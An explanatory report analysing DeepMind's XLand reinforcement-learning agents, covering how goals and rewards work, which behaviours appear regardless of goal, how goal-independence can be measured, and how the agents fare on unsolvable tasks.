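# What DeepMind's XLand agents do regardless of their goal, on solvable and unsolvable tasks

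## What is XLand, and what were its agents asked to do?

XLand is a simulated three-dimensional world, much like a plain video game, in which the AI company DeepMind trained software agents in 2021 to play a very large number of different games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the environment, the training and the results. Earlier game-playing systems had mostly mastered one game each, and the team wanted a single agent that could cope with games it had never met. The agents made substantial progress towards that. They also did things that seemed to serve no particular goal, such as throwing objects about, rearranging them and checking the result. Choosing between the possible explanations depends on what counts as a goal in XLand, what earns reward, and what an agent can perceive while it plays.

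DeepMind trained the agents with reinforcement learning. In the standard account (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning*), an agent observes its state at every time step, acts, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. By trial and error it learns a good policy, which is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In XLand the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward.

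An ordinary policy is trained on a reward that fixes a single goal. XLand's agents needed a goal-conditioned policy, which the survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines as one that produces actions from the state of the environment and the agent's current goal. It is written $\pi(a \mid o, g)$, the probability of action $a$ given observation $o$ and goal $g$. The idea goes back to work by Kaelbling in 1993, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), and in most versions a goal is a particular state to reach. Changing $g$ should change the agent's behavior, but the network can still learn to act in much the same way under many goals, at least for stretches of an episode.

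### The world

A program builds each XLand world from a grid of tiles, which are flat pieces at up to six heights and ramps between them. Four walls enclose the area. The program follows rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. In training, these rules never produced a pit that a player could not climb out of, or an upper floor without a ramp, but some of the later tests include such pits or floors.

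The terrain holds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow, which roll, fall and collide under simulated physics. Up to three players share a world. Each sees it in the first person and can walk, sidestep, turn, look up and down, grab an object with a beam, and use a gadget. A player has either a freezing gadget, which fixes an object in place for five seconds, or a tagging gadget, which removes an object or another player from the world for three seconds and then returns it to where it began the episode.

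An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed. It runs its full length whether or not any player has met a goal, so an agent with no strategy must still output an action at every step, even if that action is to stand still.

### Goals and reward

Goals in XLand are logical formulas about the physical state of the world. The building block is the predicate, a yes-or-no statement made from one of four relations:

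- *near*: the surfaces of two things are at most about one metre apart (a player's avatar is 1.65 metres tall).
- *on*: an object or player touches the upper surface of a floor of a given colour.
- *see*: for a player, the thing would appear in its field of view; between two objects, an unobstructed line joins their centres.
- *hold*: a player has the object in its beam.

Filling these relations with players, objects and floors yields 212 predicates. (This total matches the six floor colours in the paper's list, not the five mentioned in its text.) Slabs never appear in goals, but they are present in the worlds and players can use them.

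Any predicate can also be negated. Predicates joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form a goal. In the test tasks, a goal has at most three options of at most three predicates each. Stooke and colleagues calculate that even within those limits, and counting only about 200 predicates, there are more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games, too many for an agent to memorise.

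One of their examples has two options: hold a purple sphere while being near a yellow sphere, *or* be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding the yellow sphere. Written out:

$$g = \big[\text{hold(me, purple sphere)} \wedge \text{near(me, yellow sphere)}\big] \vee \big[\text{near(me, yellow sphere)} \wedge \text{see(me, opponent)} \wedge \neg\,\text{hold(opponent, yellow sphere)}\big]$$

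The reward at any step is 1 if the formula is true of the world at that step and 0 if it is false. As a calculation, each option takes the value of its lowest predicate, and the goal takes the value of its highest option:

$$r_g(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

where $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 or 0 according to whether predicate $j$ of option $i$ holds in state $s$. Here are three moments from an imagined episode with the goal above.

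| Moment | I hold purple sphere | I am near yellow sphere | I see opponent | Opponent does not hold yellow sphere | Option 1 | Option 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player carries the purple sphere; the yellow one is across the room and the opponent is out of sight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Still carrying it, the player comes within a metre of the yellow sphere | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** |
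| The player has dropped the purple sphere; the opponent, now in view beside it, has picked up the yellow one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

In the last row, the player is still next to the yellow sphere but no longer gets a reward, because the opponent interfered with the sphere. If the opponent had left it alone, the second option would have been true and the reward would have been 1. Meeting both options at once also gives a reward of 1, not 2.

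Because reward accrues at every step at which the goal is true, an agent does well by getting there early and staying there. Formally, the quantity to maximise is the expected discounted sum

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{900} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, which means that a reward 100 steps away (about 13 seconds) counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The first generations of agents trained on a modified reward.

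A game in XLand is a set of goals, one for each player. Hide and seek, for instance, needs only one predicate per player. The seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's is not to be seen. Players' goals may conflict, as here, or coincide, or have little to do with each other. A task consists of a game, a world to play it in, and the policies of the other players, called co-players. The definition includes their policies because they can change what the best behaviour is. If two players both want a sphere, the task is different when the co-player never moves than when it grabs the sphere and runs.

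### What the agent can and cannot perceive

At each step the network receives a 72-by-96-pixel colour image of what lies in front of the player. It also receives the player's acceleration, its previous action, whether it is holding something, and the distance of and force on any held object. Finally, it receives its goal. DeepMind's blog post *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) describes the goal as text, but in the paper it is a pair of small matrices that encode the formula.

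A recurrent part of the network, which carries memory from step to step, takes in the images and body readings but not the goal. A later module combines that memory with the goal, and can treat one of the goal's options as the whole goal if it estimates that option to be worth more.

The agent does not see its co-players' goals and can only infer them from how the co-players move. It also does not see its own reward. Reward shapes the agent's weights during training, but in a test episode the agent gets no signal of whether it is succeeding, even when a cube lands in the right place.

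The agent must therefore judge success by sight. The holding flag helps a little, but it shows only that the player is holding something, not which object. During training, part of the network also learned to predict from memory whether the predicates in the current goal were true. This seems to have worked. From the network's internal activations, Stooke and colleagues could distinguish states that met the goal from states that did not with a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, their threshold for counting information as present (50% would be chance). The activations did not meet that threshold for the truth of every predicate in the goal, including those in options the agent was not pursuing. By this measure, the agent keeps track of whether it has succeeded, but much less of everything else its goal mentions.

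For most goals, then, looking again at whatever it has just moved is the agent's only way to find out how it is doing.

### Training and testing

DeepMind trained five generations of agents one after another. Each generation was a population of agents learning in parallel. The best agent became a teacher for the next generation, which began by imitating it, and a co-player for later agents. The first two generations used self reward-play, which rewards an agent for making its goal true and then for making it false again; the last three used the ordinary reward. Throughout training, a filter selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that moment. By DeepMind's count, each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, across roughly 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds.

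To see whether the agents had learned anything general, the team tested them on new tasks without further training. The main test set has 11,746 tasks: 1,678 pairings of a world with a game, each played with seven different co-players. One co-player does nothing, another acts at random, and the rest are agents trained in earlier phases of the project. None of the test games or worlds appeared in training, nor did any copy of a test game with the object colours swapped. The team also removed goals that logic alone makes always true or never true. Some goals that the physics or the co-players made impossible remained, because that check could not detect them.

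Alongside these generated tasks there are 42 probe tasks, which the researchers designed by hand and also kept out of training. Many are recognisable games, such as capture the flag, hide and seek, or king of the hill. Others use worlds that the training generator could not have produced, such as one where the player must reach an object on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. A person can look at a probe task and understand what it demands, which is much harder with a random formula in a random landscape. Most of the paper's descriptions of behaviour come from watching agents on tasks of this kind, often one episode at a time, which is much weaker evidence than the test-set scores.

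Participation, the share of tasks on which an agent gets any reward at all, is the most important statistic for those scores. The bar is deliberately low, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough and an agent can get that by accident. The second-generation agent's normalised score at the 10th percentile (a tenth of the way up from its worst results) was only 23%, even though it participated in 91% of the test tasks. The normalised score divides an agent's return by an estimate of the best obtainable, taken from a mixture of trained agents, so a strong new agent can exceed 100%. The final agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and had a median of 112%.

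Participation for that final agent was 95%, or 94% on the chart in DeepMind's blog post. Stooke and colleagues add that it obtained reward on every test task that a human could solve. Unlike the measured 95%, this claim depends on the team's own judgment. They inspected the tasks on which no agent ever scored, judged them impossible and set them aside. The final agent obtained reward in 36 of the 42 probe tasks, and the six failures include some tasks that are difficult but possible.

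## What did the agents do whatever goal they were given?

In their introduction, Stooke and colleagues name three behaviours they consider widely useful, though not ideal for any particular task. The agent experiments until it recognises that it has reached a rewarding state. It seeks out another player to learn about that player's state. It tags a player who is holding an object related to the agent's goal. In a later case study, the agent also throws objects about when it has no visible way forward.

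The team did not publish how often any of these behaviours happened. They also did not start the agent repeatedly from the same position with different goals to see which parts of its behaviour stayed the same. In their one experiment that changed the goal mid-episode, they recorded scores but not behaviour.

DeepMind's team counted behaviour in two games about getting along with another player. In one, the agent gets reward when either the purple or the yellow sphere is on an orange floor, while the other player wants the yellow sphere on a grey floor, so the agent can avoid conflict by taking the purple sphere. The team saved 13 copies of the final-generation agent at equal intervals in training and ran 1,000 episodes for each of the 169 possible pairings. When a copy played against itself, later copies avoided conflict more often than earlier ones, with no clear gain in score. Because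 the goals never varied, this result shows how the agent's choices changed with training, not how they change with the goal.

| Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Throwing objects about when no route is visible | One filmed episode |
| Rearranging objects and looking at the result | One filmed episode, plus another that shows only the looking |
| Seeking out another player | One sentence in the paper's introduction |
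| Tagging a player who holds a relevant object | One sentence in the paper's introduction |
| Grabbing and holding objects under any goal | No direct statement, only indirect hints |
| Choosing the sphere that the other player does not want | Counts over 1,000 episodes per pairing, in one game |

### A climb without a ramp

In the probe task with the ramp missing, the agent must get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor. The agent first moved around a red block, apparently looking for a ramp, then began throwing objects about. About five seconds in, a slab it had thrown came to rest partly on the upper floor, and the agent used its freezing gadget to fix it in place. A moment later the slab was in front of the agent like a ramp, with the pyramid beyond, and the agent's value estimate (the network's running prediction of the reward still to come) rose sharply. The gadget freezes an object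 for only five seconds, so the agent had to climb almost at once. It walked up the slab and reached the pyramid.

Ten seconds in, the network's internal activity looked much like it did at the end of another successful episode. Stooke and colleagues call this pattern "content", but the label describes a picture of the activations and is not a finding about feelings.

The DeepMind team suggests two explanations for the throwing. The agent may have been looking for a ramp hidden underneath the objects. Or it may have learned a rule of thumb in training to increase the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of its surroundings when it does not know what to do. The team did not choose between these explanations or measure entropy in the episode. An agent searching for a ramp should look at the spot each object has just left and stop throwing objects once it has looked under all of them, while an agent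 that is only increasing disorder has no reason to do either. Nobody reported where the agent looked between throws, so the episode fits both explanations.

The agent may instead have thrown the slab in order to build a ramp. The value estimate is weak evidence against this, because it jumped only when the slab was in place and the pyramid was in view. That suggests the network had not been predicting success while the agent was throwing, though an agent could still try to build a ramp when success was unlikely. The freezing is harder to attribute to luck, since it came at the right moment and before the estimate jumped. It would be much less impressive if the agent also froze objects that had landed in useless places, but the team did not report whether it did.

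Besides the climb, DeepMind's blog post includes three more clips in which the agent uses objects to reach the pyramid in the same probe task, by different means. The post acknowledges that intention is hard to establish in this environment and that the behaviours often look accidental, but says they occur consistently. The record gives no more precise frequency.

### Three cubes in an open room

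The rearranging and checking come from another probe task, set in a big open room. The researchers had removed most objects from the part of the world that the agent could reach, leaving a black, a purple and a yellow cube. The goal was

$$g = \text{near(black, purple)} \wedge \text{near(yellow, purple)} \wedge \neg\,\text{near(black, yellow)}$$

The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. If the purple cube has width $w$ and the gaps on either side of it are $a$ and $b$, all in metres, the one-metre limit for *near* means that the line earns reward when

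$$a \le 1, \quad b \le 1, \quad a + w + b > 1.$$

Pushing the cubes tightly together fails unless the purple cube is more than a metre wide. Three yes-or-no statements have eight possible combinations, and only one earns reward. But Stooke and colleagues point out that the share of physical arrangements that earn reward is far smaller, which makes the goal hard to reach by trial and error.

The agent began by bringing the cubes together. At about ten seconds it looked over the result, in which the yellow and black cubes were too close, and started to rearrange them. It repeated this for the next few dozen seconds. At about 50 seconds it found a layout that met the goal (the team writes that the agent "stumbles upon" it), looked it over and stopped moving the cubes. If the layout lasted until the end of the episode, the agent earned reward on about 525 of the 900 steps.

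The agent gets no signal when reward begins, so its stopping at the right moment suggests that it could see the goal was met. But the network's value estimate stayed low after the cubes were in place, unlike in the climb, so it was predicting little reward even while the agent was earning it. Tests of the network's activations over many episodes suggest that the agent generally does recognise when a goal is met. In this episode, though, it may have recognised the layout without much confidence, or stopped for some other reason.

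This episode is the source of the "fallback" idea. Stooke and colleagues suggest that when the agent cannot immediately work out how to meet a goal, it plays with the objects, experiments, and checks by eye whether it has succeeded. They present this as a guess, saying the behaviour "could be" a general fallback and a potential consequence of open-ended training. DeepMind drops this caution in its blog post, where the caption to the same episode says that agents learn a generic trial-and-error behaviour and stop when they recognise the correct state. DeepMind gives no further evidence for the firmer wording.

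The episode is weak evidence that the agents have a fallback behavior they use under any goal. The goal mentions all three cubes within reach, so any agent trying to meet it would have moved them, and there was no spare object to pick up for no reason. The episode does show persistence, since the agent kept changing the layout for most of a minute and looked at the results. The team did not film the agent with a goal unrelated to cubes, so it is unclear whether it would have shuffled them in the same way.

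In another episode in the paper, the agent looked at objects without shuffling them around. Its goal had three options. The agent picked up a black pyramid, and its value estimates suggest it meant to put the pyramid on an orange floor, which was one option. About two and a half seconds into the episode, it saw a yellow sphere. Its value estimate for another option, having the pyramid near the sphere, rose sharply, and it took the pyramid there instead. Once the reward had started, it kept the pyramid close and both objects in view. The researchers interpret this as the agent making sure it had succeeded. But an agent holding a pyramid next to a sphere will tend to have both in view anyway, so this is weaker evidence of checking than the cube puzzle, where the agent looked, changed something and looked again.

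### Seeking out and tagging other players

The paper's introduction also describes the agent seeking out another player to gather information about that player's state "irrespective of its goal". "Its" could refer to the agent, which would make the behaviour independent of the agent's own goal, or to the other player, in which case the claim is only that the agent seeks out others whatever they are trying to do.

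The wording suggests that the goal is the other player's. "Its state" in the same phrase clearly means the other player's state, and the next item on the list, about tagging, ends with "irrespective of that player's intention". This reading makes the claim much weaker, because the agent cannot see other players' goals. At the start of an episode, before it has watched anyone move, it could hardly do anything except ignore those goals.

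No case study in the paper tests the stronger reading, and the closest is a description of hide and seek. As seeker, the best fourth-generation agent searched for its opponent and stood still once it had the opponent in view. The fifth-generation agent followed the opponent closely and rarely lost sight of it. But a seeker's goal is to see its opponent, so following it helps the agent achieve that goal. Other goals also give the agent a reason to find out what the co-player is doing, since 44 of the 212 predicates mention the co-player, for example whether it is holding the black cube or standing on the white floor. Evidence for the stronger reading would have to come from goals that mention no other player, and even then the agent might look for a co-player because it could interfere.

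Tagging depends on the agent's goal by definition, because the agent tags a player who is holding an object related to that goal. If the goal is about the purple sphere, the player carrying the purple sphere is a target, and if the goal changes to the black cube, so does the target. The agent does this regardless of why the other player has the object, which could do harm. One of the example games in the paper gives both players the same goal, to have the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere. If the co-player were carrying the sphere towards the pyramid, tagging the co-player would send it back to where it began the episode and delay the reward for both. Stooke and colleagues describe no such episode and give no rate for tagging of any kind.

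Footage of the agent tagging other players also doesn't show that it tags regardless of its goal. The official results video opens with a game called Tag Fiesta, in which the agent gets reward whenever another player is not touching any floor. A tagged player briefly leaves the world, so tagging earns the agent reward in that game.

The agent also seems to experiment only with objects. It could have solved one probe task by testing how a co-player responded to its movements, but it did not try this.

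### Grabbing and holding

Neither the paper nor the blog post claims that the agents pick things up and carry them around whatever their goal is, though these episodes could easily suggest it. Several pieces of evidence are relevant, but none of them measures whether the agents do this.

The agents handle objects that their goals do not mention. In the climb, the goal was to be near the pyramid, and the agent threw other objects and stood on a slab. DeepMind says that in two of the three additional clips the agent lifts a purple cube with its beam on the way to the pyramid. The blog post also mentions agents using objects to block a line of sight and to retrieve other objects. In the cases with enough detail to judge, the object helped the agent reach its goal, or might have helped, so the clips do not show agents grabbing things when there was nothing to gain.

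There is also some evidence that the agent lets go when holding an object earns no reward. In the probe task Stop Rolling, the agent gets reward while a sphere on a slope is neither touching the bottom floor nor in the agent's own beam. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, collecting reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, often trapping it against a wall and then standing still for the rest of the episode. An agent with a strong urge to hold things under any goal would do badly at this task. The word "often" suggests that the description covers several episodes, but again it includes no numbers.

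The nearest thing to a measurement is an analysis of the network's activations. The team took 60 random moments from each of 3,000 test episodes and labelled each moment by whether the agent was holding an object. They then tested which parts of the network carried this information, using the same 80% threshold for balanced accuracy as for recognising success. The recurrent part carried it, but the part that encodes the goal, which receives no other input, did not.

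Holding could still depend on the goal, because even a large effect of the goal could leave balanced accuracy below the 80% threshold. Suppose the agent held an object 75% of the time under half of all goals and 25% of the time under the other half. The best guess from the goal alone would then be right for 75% of the moments when it was holding something and 75% of those when it was not. That is a balanced accuracy of 75%, even though the agent would be holding things three times as often under some goals as under others.

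The same 180,000 labelled moments would have answered the question, because each came from an episode with a known goal. Stooke and colleagues could have compared how often the agent was holding something under goals that involve objects and under goals that do not, but they published no such breakdown. Without that count, the claim that the agents grab and hold things under any goal is an extrapolation from a few clips.

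### How far can chosen episodes be trusted?

The filmed climb is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. Stooke and colleagues mark whether the agent ever reached a rewarding state in each of the 42 probe tasks. They give Tool Use Climb 1 a cross, meaning the agent never did, although that task requires it to use objects to reach a target on a higher floor, as it does in the film.

There are a few ways this could have happened:

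- The film may show an easier task than the one on the list. The paper also mentions tasks in which the agent must build several ramps to get up several floors, and reports that it fails these. Tool Use Climb 1 could be one of them, though its one-line description mentions only a single higher floor.
- Two marks may have changed places. The team's account of failures includes tasks where a gap separates the agent from its target, yet one of the two gap tasks on the list has a tick. Swapping that tick with the cross for the climb would bring the list and the text into line.
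- The agent may succeed only rarely. Stooke and colleagues do not give the number of episodes behind each mark. If the agent made the climb in one episode out of twenty, it would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time.

The swap seems the most likely explanation because it is the only one that accounts for both the cross and the tick, but nothing in the paper confirms it.

The uncertainty matters because the episode was shown for the agent's success. But the claim that the agent throws things about when it is stuck is mostly about episodes where the throws lead nowhere. Both of the episodes behind the "entropy" and "fallback" readings end in reward. The team reports that the agent failed the tasks with several ramps, but doesn't describe what it did during them.

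If the agent threw objects about just as often when a ramp was in plain sight, being stuck would not explain the throwing. Checking this would also take footage of easy tasks and a count of throws per episode, and the published episodes include neither.

Stooke and colleagues state in the results video's description that all of its clips show the same agent, so several clips of a behavior are repeated observations of a single case. The other agents in its population trained with different settings and may not have shared its habits.

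## When does a behaviour count as independent of the goal?

A filmed XLand episode has one agent and, almost always, one goal. To show that the agent does something whatever its goal, we need to observe it in the same situation several times, with only the goal changed. If its actions barely change, its behaviour is independent of the goal. The size of the change can be measured, and researchers who work on agents with many goals had settled on a suitable measure before XLand existed.

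### Measuring how much the goal matters

The measure compares what the agent does under its actual goal with what it does on average over all goals. The average is

$$\pi_0(a \mid s) = \sum_g p(g)\,\pi(a \mid s, g)$$

where $p(g)$ is how often goal $g$ comes up and $s$ is the agent's current state. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, call $\pi_0$ a default policy. The agent never acts on it. It is roughly what someone would expect the agent to do if they could see its situation but not its goal.

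The distance between the two policies is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they come apart. Its average over goals and states is

$$I(A;G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s, g)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi(a \mid s, g)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right]$$

This is the conditional mutual information between the action and the goal, given the state. It measures how many bits of information the goal provides about the agent's next action when the state is already known. The values below are for one yes-or-no action, such as grabbing, and two equally likely goals.

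| Probability under goal 1 | Probability under goal 2 | Default policy | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the top row, the divergence from the default is 0.053 bits under goal 1 and 0.041 under goal 2, an average of 0.047. An observer who doesn't know the goal has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the agent will grab. Learning the goal removes only about 6% of that uncertainty, so grabbing would be close to goal-independent. For an agent that always grabs under one goal and never under the other, the average divergence is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no action.

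Small values can mislead. If an agent takes an action with probability 0.9 under one goal and 0.7 under the other, an observer who knew both numbers could name the goal correctly 60% of the time after one decision, but about 88% of the time after twenty separate ones. The value in the bottom row is tiny only because the action is rare, even though the agent takes it under one goal and never under the other. Tagging another player might be one such action, so for rare behaviours it is better to compare the rates directly.

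Averaging over states can also hide where the goal matters. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a T-shaped maze, where the agent starts at the foot of the T and the goal is at one end or the other of the crossbar. The agent acts the same way under both goals until it reaches the junction, which they call a decision state. With nine steps up the stem and one at the junction, the average is 0.1 bits per step, although the value at the junction is 1 bit. The maze also shows that goal-independent behaviour need not be odd, since walking up the stem is the right thing to do under both goals.

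The result also depends on which goals are averaged and how they are weighted. If every goal in the set mentions cubes, shuffling cubes will look goal-independent. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) proves that the best goal-blind prediction weights each goal by its probability given everything that has happened so far, rather than by how often it comes up overall. An agent already in the left arm of the maze is almost certainly heading for the left-hand goal, so learning the goal adds almost nothing to the prediction, and the information is close to zero. Its behaviour still depends on the goal, though, because it would turn round if someone switched the goal at that moment.

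Switching the goal is the right test for the XLand question, because a behaviour's independence from the goal depends on what happens when only the goal changes. The experimenter should therefore assign the goal anew in each situation, so that the agent's history gives no information about it and the two ways of weighting give the same result.

### Where the measure comes from

Goyal and colleagues credit van Dijk and Polani (2011) with first linking the information between actions and goals to the structure of decisions. Their own contribution was to penalise this information during training, so that an agent departs from its default policy only where this brings enough extra reward. Agents trained this way on grid mazes of two connected rooms later solved mazes of ten small rooms almost perfectly, while ordinary goal-conditioned agents solved fewer than half.

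In *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to imitate the agent without seeing the goal, instead of computing the average over goals. In their example, a simulated humanoid has to walk wherever its target is, so its gait depends much more on its body than on the target. They also showed that the gap between an agent and any goal-blind imitator is at least as large as the true information the agent's actions carry about the goal. A small gap therefore means the behaviour is close to goal-independent, but a large gap may only mean that the imitator is poor. Their imitator sees the agent's whole history instead of only the current state, which suits XLand, where an agent sees only what is in front of it.

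These methods deliberately push agents towards goal-independent behaviour. None of the XLand training losses that Stooke and colleagues list penalises dependence on the goal, so any goal-independent behaviour in XLand agents arose without a loss term designed to produce it.

### Always, or only until the goal is met?

"The agent shuffles objects whatever its goal" could mean that it shuffles them all the time under every goal, or that under every goal it shuffles them only when it neither recognises that the goal is met nor sees how to meet it. The second is a fallback behaviour, which the measure above can miss.

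Suppose that four goals are equally likely, and that in some state one of them is already met and the other three are not. The agent moves objects with probability 0.9 under each of the three unmet goals, and with probability 0.1 under the goal that is met. The default policy is 0.7, and the information comes to about 0.41 bits, so by this measure the goal matters a good deal. Among the three unmet goals alone, the information is exactly zero. The agent does the same thing under all of them, and the goal makes a difference only by settling whether there is still something to do. To detect a fallback, then, one has to measure

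$$I(A;G \mid X,\, U = 1)$$

where $X$ is the agent's history and $U = 1$ marks the moments at which the agent neither recognises success nor sees a way to it.

The XLand episodes fit this better than constant activity. In the three-cube puzzle, the agent stopped moving the cubes once their layout met the goal, and in the climb it went up the slab once the slab formed a usable ramp. An agent that shuffled and threw things all the time, whatever its goal, would have carried on doing so.

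But each episode has a single goal, so the stopping might have nothing to do with the goal. An agent that always leaves three cubes alone once they form a neat line would look the same, and so would one that stops shuffling objects after about a minute. The network does track time, as its memory activations clearly show whether an episode is in its first half. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to freeze the episode at the finished layout, give the agent a goal that this layout does not meet, and see whether the shuffling starts again.

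The claim could also become impossible to refute. If an agent behaves differently under two unmet goals, one can always reply that it must have seen a way to meet one of them. So $U$ needs a definition that does not refer to the behaviour itself. The obvious candidate is the network's value estimate. This works for the climb, where the estimate jumped when the slab was in place. It works badly for the cubes, where the estimate stayed low after the agent had stopped. By this measure, the agent still saw no success and should have gone on shuffling. Using the true reward would avoid the problem, but a state can meet the goal without the agent recognising it.

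### Changing the goal in mid-episode

The DeepMind team ran one experiment that changed only the goal. They sampled 500 tasks from the test set, each with a single predicate as its goal, and lengthened the episodes from 900 steps to 1,350. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, which the team did not score. Then they gave it a different goal and scored the remaining 900 steps. The co-players stood still throughout. In training, an agent's goal had never changed during an episode.

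Stooke and colleagues also ran the same games with the agent's memory wiped when the goal changed, as though a new episode had begun. The agent scored almost exactly the same with and without the wipe. They take this as evidence that the agent copes with a change of goal, and it is good evidence because it comes from hundreds of tasks. An agent that kept pursuing its old goal would have scored worse than one that could not remember it.

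The result is much weaker evidence about goal-independent behaviour, because the team compared scores, not actions. An agent that resorts to throwing objects around whenever its goal is unmet could pass this test as easily as one that doesn't. Single-predicate goals are also the simplest in XLand, and the agent probably gets stuck on them less often than it did on the cube puzzle.

The lack of a visible head start is a little surprising, because an agent with its memory intact should know where some of the objects are after 450 steps in a world. Perhaps the memory is not much use over that length of time, or perhaps it did help but some leftover effect of the old goal cancelled the benefit. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

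### Where the goal enters the network

The agent's design may help explain why it copes with the change. Its memory is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and does not receive the goal. The goal attention module, or GOAT, combines this memory with the goal.

The module uses the encoded goal as a query to pick out whatever in the memory's output bears on that goal, and does the same separately for each of the goal's options. For the whole goal and for each option, it then estimates the reward the agent would collect by pursuing it until the end of the episode. The goal or option with the highest estimate counts most in the result, which passes to a small network that sets the probabilities of the agent's actions.

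The module has no memory of its own. The team put it after the LSTM so that the network could work out what a different goal would imply at any moment, without replaying the episode from the start. They write that this splits the agent's reasoning into "goal conditioned and goal invariant (recurrent) parts", and that it is "arguably" why the agent handles changes of goal so well. This explanation is a guess, because they did not report a goal-change test on an agent without the module. In another experiment they replaced the module with a simpler design, and the score at the 10th percentile fell by roughly 30%, but that result doesn't show how the simpler agent handles changes of goal.

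The agent's behaviour can depend on its goal even though its memory does not take the goal as input. Every action depends on the output of a module that reads the goal, and that module can map the same memory to quite different actions. The memory also carries indirect information about the goal. The agent's observations include its own previous action, which it chose using the goal, and what it sees depends on where it has gone in pursuit of the goal. A memory full of yellow spheres, for example, is a strong hint about the goal. However, the module may have learned to produce nearly the same action under many goals in some situations.

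The design would make this easy to check, at least for single actions. One could take a recorded moment, hold the memory's output fixed, feed in a hundred different goals and read off the probability of grabbing under each. The measure is calculated from these probabilities. Throwing objects around takes many steps, so checking it would require whole episodes. An XLand world always starts in the same state, so one could run it repeatedly and change only the goal. Stooke and colleagues published neither comparison.

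### Three explanations that answer different questions

Suppose the comparison did show that the agents shuffle and throw objects under any unmet goal. That would establish the pattern without explaining it. There are three candidate explanations:

| Explanation | Definition | Question it answers | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training artifact | The behaviour is owed to a particular feature of the training process or task set | Where did it come from? | Agents trained without that feature behave in the same way |
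| Instrumental habit | The behaviour is there because it helps with many different goals | What is it good for? | Agents that can't do it score just as well across many goals |
| Standing disposition | The agent tends to act this way when certain conditions hold, whether or not it helps | What form does it take now? | The behaviour disappears where it serves no purpose |

More than one of these can be true of the same behaviour. A woman who grew up in London looks right before she steps off the kerb because British traffic keeps to the left. If she had grown up in Paris, she would look left first. Her habit helps her on any errand in London, but she still looks right on holiday in Paris, where it no longer helps because the nearest cars come from the left.

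The explanations overlap at one point, since saying that an instrumental habit exists because it helps is partly a claim about its origin. Self reward-play, which rewarded agents for undoing a goal as well as meeting it, might have taught them to keep moving things. If later training on ordinary reward kept this behaviour because it earned reward under many goals, it is both an artifact and an instrumental habit. If it survived only because each generation began by imitating the last, it is just an artifact, even if it occasionally helps.

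A low value of $I(A;G \mid S)$ does not favour any of the three. A standing disposition can also depend on the goal. For example, an agent could have a standing disposition to tag whoever holds a relevant object, although its target would change with the goal.

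## What do the agents do when a task cannot be solved?

Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind don't describe or count what their final agent did on the tasks where it got no reward, which were about 5% of the 11,746 test tasks, or roughly 590. They explain why these tasks gave no reward, but they describe failures only on a few probe tasks, which were hard but probably not impossible. Unsolvable tasks should be a good place to look for fallback behaviour, since the agent never reaches a rewarding state to stop in.

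### Which tasks gave no reward?

All but one of the failed test tasks require the co-player to hold an object or stand on a floor of a given colour. In the remaining task, a rare bug in the physics simulation puts the object the agent needs out of reach.

Six of the 42 probe tasks also have a cross in the team's list.

| Task | What the agent must do | Can any policy get reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks about holding | Make the co-player hold an object | No, unless the co-player picks it up of its own accord |
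| Test tasks about floors | Make the co-player stand on a given floor | No, in the team's judgment |
| Test task with the physics bug | Use an object that lies out of reach | No |
| Make Follow Easy, Make Follow Hard | Lead a co-player that follows the agent onto a given floor | Yes for the easy version; probably for the hard one |
| Sheep Herder | Make the co-player stand near a set of objects | Probably |
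| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that is in view but has no direct route to it | Probably |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to get up to a higher floor | Yes, if this is the climb in the film |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object on the far side of a wide gap | Probably |

The holding tasks are the most clearly impossible. The agent can tag a player who is holding something, but it cannot put an object into another player's beam. The floor tasks are less clear. Stooke and colleagues write only that putting a co-player on a floor "can" be impossible, and in King of the Hill their agent was able to push a co-player away when it came near. A patient human might sometimes be able to push a motionless co-player onto the right floor, but the team describes no trials with human players that would settle this.

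Whether a task is solvable also depends on the co-player. Suppose the agent's goal is for the co-player to hold the yellow sphere. The task is impossible if the co-player never moves, but a co-player that acts at random may eventually grab the sphere, and the agent then gets reward without having done anything to cause it. The same game in the same world can therefore be impossible with one of the seven test co-players and possible with another.

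The agent does much better when it has to stop a co-player from doing something. In the probe task Nowhere To Hide, it succeeds in keeping a motionless co-player from touching the floor of a tower, presumably by tagging the co-player. Tagging can make "the co-player is on the white floor" false for a few seconds, but it does little to make the statement true, because a tagged player returns to where it started.

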